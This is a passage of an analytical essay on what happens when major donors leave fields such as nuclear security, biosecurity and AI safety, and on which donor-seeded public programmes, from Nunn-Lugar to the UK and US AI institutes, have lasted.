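| 2021 | $27.2 million |
| 2023 | $23 million |

MacArthur made its last grant decisions in mid-2022, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. If the database counts grants in the year a funder awards them, the 2023 total includes none of its money. Without MacArthur, the old average would have been $32 million. In 2023 the other funders together, including Longview if its grants are in the data, gave $9 million less than that. Toma's forecast seems to have gone wrong because she assumed they would keep giving as before.

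Her average also hid a rise and a fall. Most of the decline from the 2018 peak had happened by 2020, before MacArthur announced that it was leaving, although Cirincione blames its withdrawal for halving the money. Large grants that cover several years can exaggerate such swings. Funders also report their own grants, anonymous donors are missing from the data, and the latest years may be incomplete. Funding fairly clearly fell, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

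Closures are even harder to attribute to MacArthur's exit. Cirincione writes that Women's Action for New Directions closed in 2022 and that Global Zero, one of the largest groups in the field, "collapsed" in 2023. The first closure came before MacArthur's final payments ended. He also blames weak public support and the groups' failure to achieve lasting policy changes.

Some grantees survived the loss of MacArthur's money. The Arms Control Association had been getting $400,000 a year from the foundation, a quarter of its $1.6 million budget, and was still campaigning in 2025. No public count shows how many experts left the field, so Toma's prediction of a brain drain remains untested. Those who lost their jobs had fewer places to go because the Trump administration was cutting federal staff and research grants at the same time (Arms Control Association, *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce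 the Nuclear Threat?*, 2025).

### The Carnegie-led consortium

In April 2025 Carnegie announced that it and several partners would give $10.2 million over two years through a Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* names the partners as Longview, Founders Pledge (which advises entrepreneurs on giving) and PAX sapiens (a peacebuilding foundation). An anonymous donor also contributed. That is $5.1 million a year, almost exactly the gap Toma had predicted. But Carnegie was already a major funder and Toma had already counted Longview's money, so only part of the money can help close the gap.

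Applicants submit one proposal, which Carnegie passes to the other members. Each decides for itself what to fund, and members can match one another's contributions. Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, argue that sharing the work of reviewing applications will attract more donors. It has attracted one so far, the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, which joined by January 2026.

In the first round, the consortium's members chose 12 projects worth $5.44 million from nearly 500 applications, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the proposals that members found promising at more than $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8% of that amount.

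Eleven of the 12 projects have at least two named funders, which should protect them if one funder leaves. But the awards of $190,000 to $680,000 pay for particular projects, such as a study of how to verify that no country has put nuclear weapons in space. MacArthur's final grants to its ten main organisations could also pay for rent or an expert's salary between projects. A think tank that wins a consortium grant may therefore still be unable to keep its staff.

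A second call opened in April 2026, offering grants from $50,000 to $1 million. Carnegie has also continued to give on its own, and announced another $8.2 million for 20 organisations on the day of the consortium's first awards (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026)). It is now the largest private funder in the field, so nuclear experts now depend on Carnegie as they once did on MacArthur. Belcher still describes funding as "dangerously low relative to the risks" in Ploughshares' *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025), although Ploughshares raises money for the field and so has an interest in saying this.

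### The FTX Future Fund, Sloan and Breakthrough Energy

The FTX Future Fund left more abruptly than MacArthur did. It used money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues to support work on AI, pandemics and other long-run risks. The fund launched in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

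People who had left jobs or hired staff because of a promised grant had no income to cover their living costs or the wages. Grantees who had already received their money did not know whether they could keep it. In a US bankruptcy, the managers of the failed company's estate can try to recover some payments made in the previous two years, and sometimes earlier ones. Gifts are especially open to these claims because the company got nothing of equal value in return. A charity therefore had to leave its grant unspent or risk having to repay it from other income.

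The Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, said it would return its $1.25 million from FTX. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed in 2023 to repay about $26.8 million, equal to everything FTX had given it in 2022. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees that had lost FTX funding, which helped some of them survive but left AI safety and biosecurity relying more heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna.

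Sloan, by contrast, ended its biosecurity programme in 2010 as planned, after ten years. Even so, apparently no private funder replaced it until Open Philanthropy arrived about five years later. The federal government was spending billions of dollars on biosecurity by then, which probably did more than careful planning to keep Sloan's former grantees in work. Nuclear groups had no comparable government funding to rely on when MacArthur left, and some, including the Arms Control Association, refuse US government money to protect their independence.

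Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy invests in clean technology and used to employ climate policy specialists. In March 2025 it dismissed dozens of people, including its US policy team and its staff in Europe, but kept its investment business. Press reports linked the decision to Donald Trump's return to office, which had left climate advocates with little influence in Washington. Four months later, Congress cut back many of the clean energy tax credits that Gates had lobbied for in 2022. A few more specialists would probably not have saved the credits, but a donor who leaves when politics turn hostile withdraws support for existing laws when they are most at risk.

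The dismissed staff were also in a weaker position than MacArthur's grantees. A think tank that loses a grant still has a board, a name and a record to show other donors. Breakthrough's policy team belonged to the donor's own organisation, so once Gates closed it there was nothing for anyone else to fund.

### How to reduce the damage

How long a grantee can survive depends on its savings and on how much of its income came from the departing donor. Suppose a think tank spends $2 million a year and has $1 million in reserve. If a donor who supplied 60% of its income leaves without warning, it is short of $1.2 million a year, and the reserve lasts ten months. If the donor supplied 25%, as MacArthur did for the Arms Control Association, the reserve lasts two years. More generally, a reserve worth $r$ years of spending can replace a donor who supplied a share $s$ of the budget for

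$$\frac{r}{s}$$

years. A final grant equal to the donor's usual annual support adds one more year in either case.

Grantees struggle to build reserves from project grants because they have to spend the money on the project. Donors who want their grantees to keep operating after the funding ends should therefore give some unrestricted money well before they plan to leave. They should also pay as much of a promised grant as possible in advance. Even this would not have fully protected the Future Fund's grantees, since FTX's bankruptcy estate could pursue money they had already received.

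Advance notice is most useful when there are other donors to approach. MacArthur was also winding down its climate and criminal justice programmes, and told other funders about the gaps it would leave. Inside Philanthropy reported in 2024 that this had already brought new money into both fields, but said nuclear security faced the most acute difficulties because it had so few funders. A donor leaving a field with few funders should look for a successor before announcing a date, and preferably before its own experts have left.

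Not every grantee needs to survive. Toma, who once closed an organisation herself, writes that funders sometimes keep a favourite group on "philanthropic life-support", giving it enough money to exist but too little to do its work well. Merging two weak groups may preserve more expertise than giving each a small final grant.

A donor could also cap its funding from the start at, say, half of any group's budget. This would make a later departure much less harmful and give groups a reason to find other supporters. But where nobody else will pay, the cap would leave good work undone. For an organisation working on a neglected risk, ten years of funding from one donor may be worth having even if the organisation closes when the donor leaves.

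## Which public programmes outlast their donors

When MacArthur left the nuclear field, many of its grantees had no government budget to fall back on. A public programme that a donor helped to start should be safer because taxpayers fund it, though governments also abandon programmes, sometimes leaving a law in force while nobody does the work it describes.

### A test of lasting capacity

Public records can show whether a government has taken over a task for good. Four things are worth checking:

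- A law names the programme and gives it duties.
- The government has paid for it from the ordinary budget for at least three years in a row, and no donor covers the core costs.
- The people who do the work are on the public payroll, and the government refills their posts when they leave.
- The work has continued for at least a year under a different governing party.

These thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance stops a donor from choosing whichever measure makes its own grants look best.

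A law helps a programme last because a US president can close an office that another president created by order, but only Congress can repeal a statute. The law doesn't guarantee funding, however. Congress usually *authorises* a programme in one law and *appropriates* its money in another, so an office authorised to spend $20 million a year may receive half of that, or nothing.

Surviving one change of the party in the White House is weak evidence that a programme will last. If fragile programmes had an even chance of surviving each change, half would survive one, but only one in 64 would survive six. The White House has changed party six times since Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar law in 1991, but only once since the US government set up an office to test AI.

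### Patashnik and Carpenter on what makes programmes last

*Reforms at Risk*, by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, follows major US reforms after Congress passed them. It argues that the reforms that last destroy the old network of agencies, committees and interest groups around a policy and change the politics of the subject. When Congress deregulated the airlines, for example, it abolished the board that had controlled fares. Airlines then built hubs and bought aircraft for a competitive market, so few of them stood to gain from a return to regulation. A 1996 law to phase out many farm subsidies left the farm lobby and the agriculture committees in place, and when crop prices fell, Congress started paying again.

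Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, says that Patashnik chose to study reforms that served the general public and had no powerful interest groups behind them. Most policies on niche technology risks fit that description. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, advise analysts to ask whether a policy will strengthen or undermine its own support once it is in force. A new laboratory inspectorate, for example, might win over companies that sell safety equipment or alienate biologists whose experiments it delays.

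Reformers may not have long to find such supporters. Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's effort to reform government, points out in *Reinventing Reform* that leaders are often out of power by the time their reforms produce results.

Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, studied agencies instead of laws. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2020), he asks why the US Post Office and the Department of Agriculture became politically independent between 1862 and 1928 while the Interior Department did not. An independent agency, in his sense, can pursue its own agenda even when politicians and organised interests oppose it (American Affairs). According to Legal Planet's summary of his answer, *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), mid-level bureau chiefs built a reputation for competence and public spirit, and won allies as different as farmers, academics and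 businesses. They could then introduce parcel post and a farm advice service even when Congress was indifferent or hostile.

Patashnik's theory suggests that donors should find groups that will lose something if the programme ends. Carpenter's suggests that they should help the agency hire good people early and then leave it to earn its own allies, since an agency hasn't really earned its reputation if it comes from a donor's publicity.

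### Nunn-Lugar after 1991

The programme that Carnegie's grantees helped to shape became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction. Congress began appropriating money for it directly in fiscal 1994, and it has usually received $300 million to $500 million a year since. It helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus send all their nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996, and by 2013 it had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads.

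After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they cut the programme's budget and soon barred it from paying for housing and job retraining, which critics considered foreign aid. Congress kept paying to destroy weapons, which was much easier to defend as spending on American security.

By then the programme had supporters of its own. Congress had told officials to use American technology and expertise where feasible, so US engineering firms won contracts to dismantle missiles and submarines. In 1998 the Pentagon created the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose staff took over the work. Foundations still funded research on how to improve the programme, but the programme did not need their money to operate.

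In October 2012 Russia said it would not renew the agreement that allowed the programme to operate there, and the agreement expired the following June. A narrower one replaced it, but Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation at the end of 2014. Congress had created the programme for one country's weapons, so it could easily have closed then.

In 2003 Congress allowed the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme to work outside the former Soviet Union, and it soon helped Albania destroy a stock of chemical weapons. In 2014 it helped pay to neutralise Syrian chemical weapons aboard an American ship. Work on biological threats, such as securing collections of dangerous pathogens and helping foreign laboratories detect outbreaks, became the largest part of its budget. In 2014 Congress also combined the programme's scattered legal powers into one statute.

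When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it claimed that biological laboratories the programme had supported there were making weapons. The claim was false but spread widely, including among some American commentators. Congress continued to fund the programme despite this.

Nunn retired from the Senate in January 1997 and Lugar lost his primary in 2012, so the programme has also outlasted both of its sponsors. It meets all four parts of the test, although its budget has shrunk in real terms. It received roughly $350 million a year between 2018 and 2025, which buys less than half of what $400 million bought in 1992. The Trump administration asked for less than $300 million for fiscal 2026.

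### Three attempts to make biosecurity permanent

#### The strategy that a donor-funded commission wanted

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense began in 2014 as a private panel. Its chairs were Joe Lieberman, a former Democratic senator who had become an independent, and Tom Ridge, a Republican who had been the first secretary of homeland security. Open Philanthropy was among its funders. In October 2015 the panel published 33 recommendations. One was to create a single national strategy for biological threats, because more than a dozen agencies had responsibility for them and nobody coordinated the work.

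In December 2016 Congress ordered four departments to write such a strategy. Trump's first administration published it in September 2018, and Biden's published a new one in October 2022. Members of the panel knew many of the legislators involved and pressed them for the law, so the panel probably deserves some credit. But Congress's auditors had called for a national strategy years before the panel existed, and the Ebola epidemic had just shown why one might be useful.

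The requirement survived two changes of party, partly because a strategy has no staff or budget of its own and so costs little to produce. The commission had won a lasting legal duty, but the coordination that the strategy was supposed to bring remained weak. In 2020 the auditors found that agencies still lacked a clear process for making joint spending decisions.

#### The White House pandemic office

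After the Ebola epidemic, President Obama's administration created a global health security team on the National Security Council staff. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, broke it up in 2018 and moved its work to other teams. When COVID-19 arrived two years later, many people blamed this decision for the slow response, though Bolton denied it had made any difference.

To try to stop this from happening again, Congress created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022, which Democrat Patty Murray and Republican Richard Burr wrote. Biden opened it in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and physician, and it grew to about 20 people.

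Friedrichs left when Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The administration reportedly expected Gerald Parker, its senior biosecurity adviser, to lead the office, but Parker resigned in July. By mid-2025 the office reportedly had no staff, although the law that created it was still in force.

This is a clear case of a legal mandate without capacity. Congress can require a president to have an office, but it can't easily make him hire good people or listen to them. The office had existed for only 18 months, too little time to build the kind of reputation Carpenter describes. No company lost a contract when the office's staff left, and few voters had heard of it. FTX's collapse had also ended funding for Guarding Against Pandemics, one of the few organisations with a reason to notice that the staff had gone.

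#### Rules for companies that make DNA

A company that sells made-to-order DNA can *screen* its orders by comparing each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and by checking who the customer is. The US government published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, after Sloan had spent years supporting work on the problem. Open Philanthropy later paid for screening tools and for groups that wanted stronger rules.

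In October 2023 Biden's executive order on AI made part of this guidance a condition of federal funding. Scientists with federal grants would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened their customers' orders. The executive order told the White House science office to write a screening framework, which was published in April 2024. It covered synthetic DNA because the administration worried that AI could help an amateur design or build a pathogen.

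Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In May 2025 he signed his own order on biological research, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and required them to make it enforceable. They missed the deadline and had still not published a replacement at the end of 2025. At that point, no federal law required companies to screen anything.

The gap arose because the rule depended on executive orders, and the new administration cancelled the old rule before it had written its own. Partisan disagreement doesn't explain it, since both presidents wanted screening. Bills to put screening into law have had sponsors in both parties. They also have potential allies in industry, because many of the largest DNA companies already screen voluntarily and compete with firms that save money by not screening. A statute that made every firm pay the same cost would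 therefore have the sort of business support that Patashnik considers important, which the pandemic office never had.

### The Inflation Reduction Act's energy credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 was the largest climate law in US history. Analysts first expected it to provide about $370 billion for energy and climate over ten years, mainly through tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars, batteries and other technologies. Democrats passed it without any Republican votes, using a procedure that lets some budget bills avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

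Donors played a part in passing the Inflation Reduction Act, but there is little evidence that it was a large one. Bill Gates reportedly urged Joe Manchin and Chuck Schumer to keep negotiating. Foundations helped fund research groups that estimated the bill would cut emissions by about 40% from 2005 levels by 2030, which gave wavering Democrats a reason to accept a compromise. But Manchin had the deciding vote, and he settled the terms with Schumer in private. Tax credits for wind and solar power also predated these donors' interest by many years. Any climate law that Democrats passed with only 50 Senate seats would probably have looked similar.

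The law's supporters expected its spending to survive because most of the new factories and power projects were planned for Republican districts, whose representatives would presumably not want to lose them. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits.

In July 2025 nearly all of them voted for a budget law that removed many of those credits. It ended the credits for electric cars within three months and those for home efficiency by the end of the year, and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects. The savings were estimated at around $500 billion over ten years. This is more than the $370 billion the whole package was first expected to cost, because the credits had no overall cap and forecasters later expected far more people to claim them. Republicans used the same procedure Democrats had used three years earlier, and the vice president again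 broke a tie in the Senate.

Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture did much better. Utilities and oil companies wanted several of these, and Republican senators had supported some of them long before 2022. This only partly fits Patashnik's theory. Benefits did create defenders, but they had a weak argument against a party's main budget bill when planned factories had not yet hired many workers. Ten more years of construction might have made the wind and solar credits much harder to cut.

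Unlike the other programmes, the credits had the support of large industries and millions of voters, but the losses were still heavy. Being written into law with a huge budget did not make up for getting no votes from the other party.

### The UK and US AI institutes

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. At the AI Safety Summit that November, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and President Biden's administration announced a similar institute the same week. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards.

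Both governments hired specialists from outside the civil service. Hogarth recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and leading universities. Jade Leung, now the British institute's chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy supported. In 2024 the American institute appointed Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had led work at OpenAI on making models follow their users' intentions, then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose donors had included Open Philanthropy.

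Critics attributed these appointments to a donor's network. Politico reported in September 2023 that people and organisations with ties to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's plans. The following spring, the technology site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees objected to Christiano because they feared his links to the movement would compromise the agency's objectivity. Leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee had already asked NIST how it would choose outside research partners.

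None of these reports showed that a donor paid for either institute's core work. Governments supplied the budgets from the start. Donors had earlier paid for jobs and research that gave a small number of people relevant experience. In this respect the institutes resemble the Nunn-Lugar case more than the Horizon fellowship.

#### Donors or ChatGPT?

The timing suggests that ChatGPT prompted the two governments to set up offices to test advanced models. Donors had been funding research on catastrophic AI risk for years before 2023, but both governments created their offices within a year of ChatGPT's release.

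Britain also provides some evidence of what the donors' work achieved without such a shock. In its 2021 national AI strategy, the government promised to take the long-term risk from advanced AI seriously, but it did not create an institute or hire a team of testers to examine that risk.

It is hard to know what governments would have done after ChatGPT if no donor had been interested. Japan, Singapore and South Korea set up AI safety institutes in 2024, although they had far fewer donor-funded safety groups. But they may have been following Britain and the United States, so their decisions don't show that they would have had the idea themselves. Many of the British institute's recruits had also gained their expertise at AI companies, where foundations did not pay their salaries.

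Donors probably had more influence on what the institutes tested. The Alignment Research Center had examined OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release in March 2023, when hardly any civil servants could have done so. A government that wanted to act quickly could copy an existing method and hire some of the people who had developed it. Without the donors, Sunak and Biden would very likely still have created AI offices of some kind, but these might have focused on consumer protection or discrimination and taken longer to start testing for biological or cyber risks.

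#### The British institute in 2026

The British institute has already survived a change of governing party. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 general election, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on crime and national security, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, is now one of its two directors, and in that role he wrote to a Labour prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

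The institute also has a budget for several years ahead. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the government allotted it £240 million in 2025, when the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) lists £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. That is a cut of 9% followed by a freeze, so inflation will reduce what the institute can do. DSIT says the money is enough to maintain current operations and treats all its figures as a guide.

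In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded DSIT. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that the decision put the government under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI. The institute continued to work. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament that September by the minister for AI, relies on the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

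No statute protects the institute or gives it powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the institute's work invaluable but stresses that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. A company can refuse to let it test a model before release. The committee wanted the institute to have a legal right of access, and listed the lack of one among ten gaps in British safeguards.

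Even so, the institute has done much of what Carpenter would recommend. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published lists of vulnerabilities that it found in their models, that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. Companies and officials therefore have practical reasons to want it to continue. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and so has an interest in how people see these institutes.)

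#### The American centre in 2026

Trump revoked the order on AI that had guided the American institute's early work, but he kept the institute, which his administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, took the continuation of the centre's core work as a sign of bipartisan support. In May 2026 the centre announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate models before release (Fortune, 2026).

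Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, but he was gone within days. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, attributes this to the White House discovering that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder version, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork. Neither account mentions any objection to a donor, and his past employer was at least part of the problem.

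Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

The centre has also lost some of its ability to build a reputation, and companies, journalists and legislators have little reason to defend an agency whose work they never see. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The ban was evidently not complete, because the centre and the British institute released a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, complained in August that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship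 in Chinese models, although Trump's own AI plan had called for them.

By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) quotes some critics' fear that political appointees will soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. It also includes the opposite argument, that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because the officials might have more influence on decisions and less freedom to contradict them in public.

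Congress has given the centre $10 million in each of three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ABC News puts this at about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer says Britain spends almost six times as much. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, bringing the centre's total for the year to about $15 million. The loan is useful, but it is not the regular funding that keeps specialists in their jobs.

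In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum but then withdrew the proposal. House rules capped the authorisation at $20 million, and the committee's chairman wanted to settle the amount later.

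The bill has a wide range of supporters, whose support does not depend on grants from Coefficient Giving. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, praised the centre's research in a letter to the administration. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the centre could use more resources, and OpenAI also asked for more. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, complains that the centre lacks a statute and proper funding.

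But the support has not yet produced any funding. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft for committee members and staff on 12 November.

### What the lasting programmes have in common

| Programme | Donors' role | Trigger | Sponsors | Legal basis | Budget | Latest state |
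|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-Lugar | Paid for research and introductions | Soviet collapse | Both parties | Statute, 1991 | About $350 million a year, 2018–2025 | Active, mostly outside Russia |
| National biodefence strategy | Helped fund the commission that urged it | Ebola | Both parties | Statute, 2016 | None of its own | Versions published in 2018 and 2022 |
| White House pandemic office | Paid for some lobbying | COVID-19 | Both parties | Statute, 2022 | Enough for about 20 staff under Biden | Reportedly empty by mid-2025 |
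| DNA screening rules | Funded research, tools and advocacy | Advances in biology and AI | Presidents of both parties | Executive orders | Small | Replacement overdue at the end of 2025 |
| Inflation Reduction Act energy credits | Funded analysis; some lobbying | Democratic control of Congress and the White House | Democrats | Statute, 2022 | About $370 billion over ten years, as first estimated | Many credits cut in 2025 |
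| UK AI Security Institute | Had supported some of its experts | ChatGPT | Conservatives; Labour kept it | No statute | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | Active and influential |
| US AI centre | Had supported some of its experts | ChatGPT | Democrats; Republicans kept it | No statute; a bill is pending | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Active, but without a permanent head |

Only Nunn-Lugar meets every criterion. The British institute meets those for budget, staff and survival, but has no legal mandate. The American centre has survived a change of party and received its $10 million three years in a row, but staff departures and an unfilled directorship make it doubtful that it meets the staff criterion.

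A statute alone is a poor predictor of whether a programme will last. The pandemic office has a statute but reportedly no staff, while the British institute is flourishing without one. This is partly because a British government with a majority in the Commons can usually repeal a law as easily as it can close a directorate, so a statute would protect a programme less in Britain than in the United States.

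The programmes that lasted tended to have support from both parties, although sometimes only after they had begun. Labour inherited the British institute, and Trump inherited the American one. The energy credits never had bipartisan support as a package and were cut the most. But the pandemic office also had sponsors from both parties, so bipartisan support at the time of the vote is not enough to make a programme last.

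Nunn-Lugar and the British institute differ most clearly from the pandemic office in that someone other than a donor regularly used their work. Defence officials needed weapons destroyed, contractors wanted the business, and British ministers wanted to know what new AI models could do. Public money also paid for the core work of both programmes almost from the beginning, and it covered most of the nuclear fuel bank's cost. Donors helped with the ideas and the people. If they had left, outside research would have slowed, but the staff would still have been paid.

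A government that already values a programme will fund it properly and consult its staff, so funding and consultation may be signs that a programme was going to last rather than reasons it did. Personalisation doesn't distinguish very well between programmes that lasted and those that didn't. Critics attacked the donor links of both AI institutes, and both survived, while the pandemic office lost its staff without any campaign against its donors.

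Seven programmes are also far too few to settle the matter. Six conditions that can each be present or absent produce 64 combinations, and the table has examples of at most seven. Several programmes are only a few years old, and the comparison will change if Congress passes Obernolte's bill or a future British government closes its institute to save £60 million.

The table is also biased towards well-known successes, because every programme in it became government policy. Biden's $30 billion pandemic plan, for example, is missing because Congress never funded it. The table therefore offers some evidence of what helps a programme survive after a government adopts it, but not of how often a donor's money gets one adopted.
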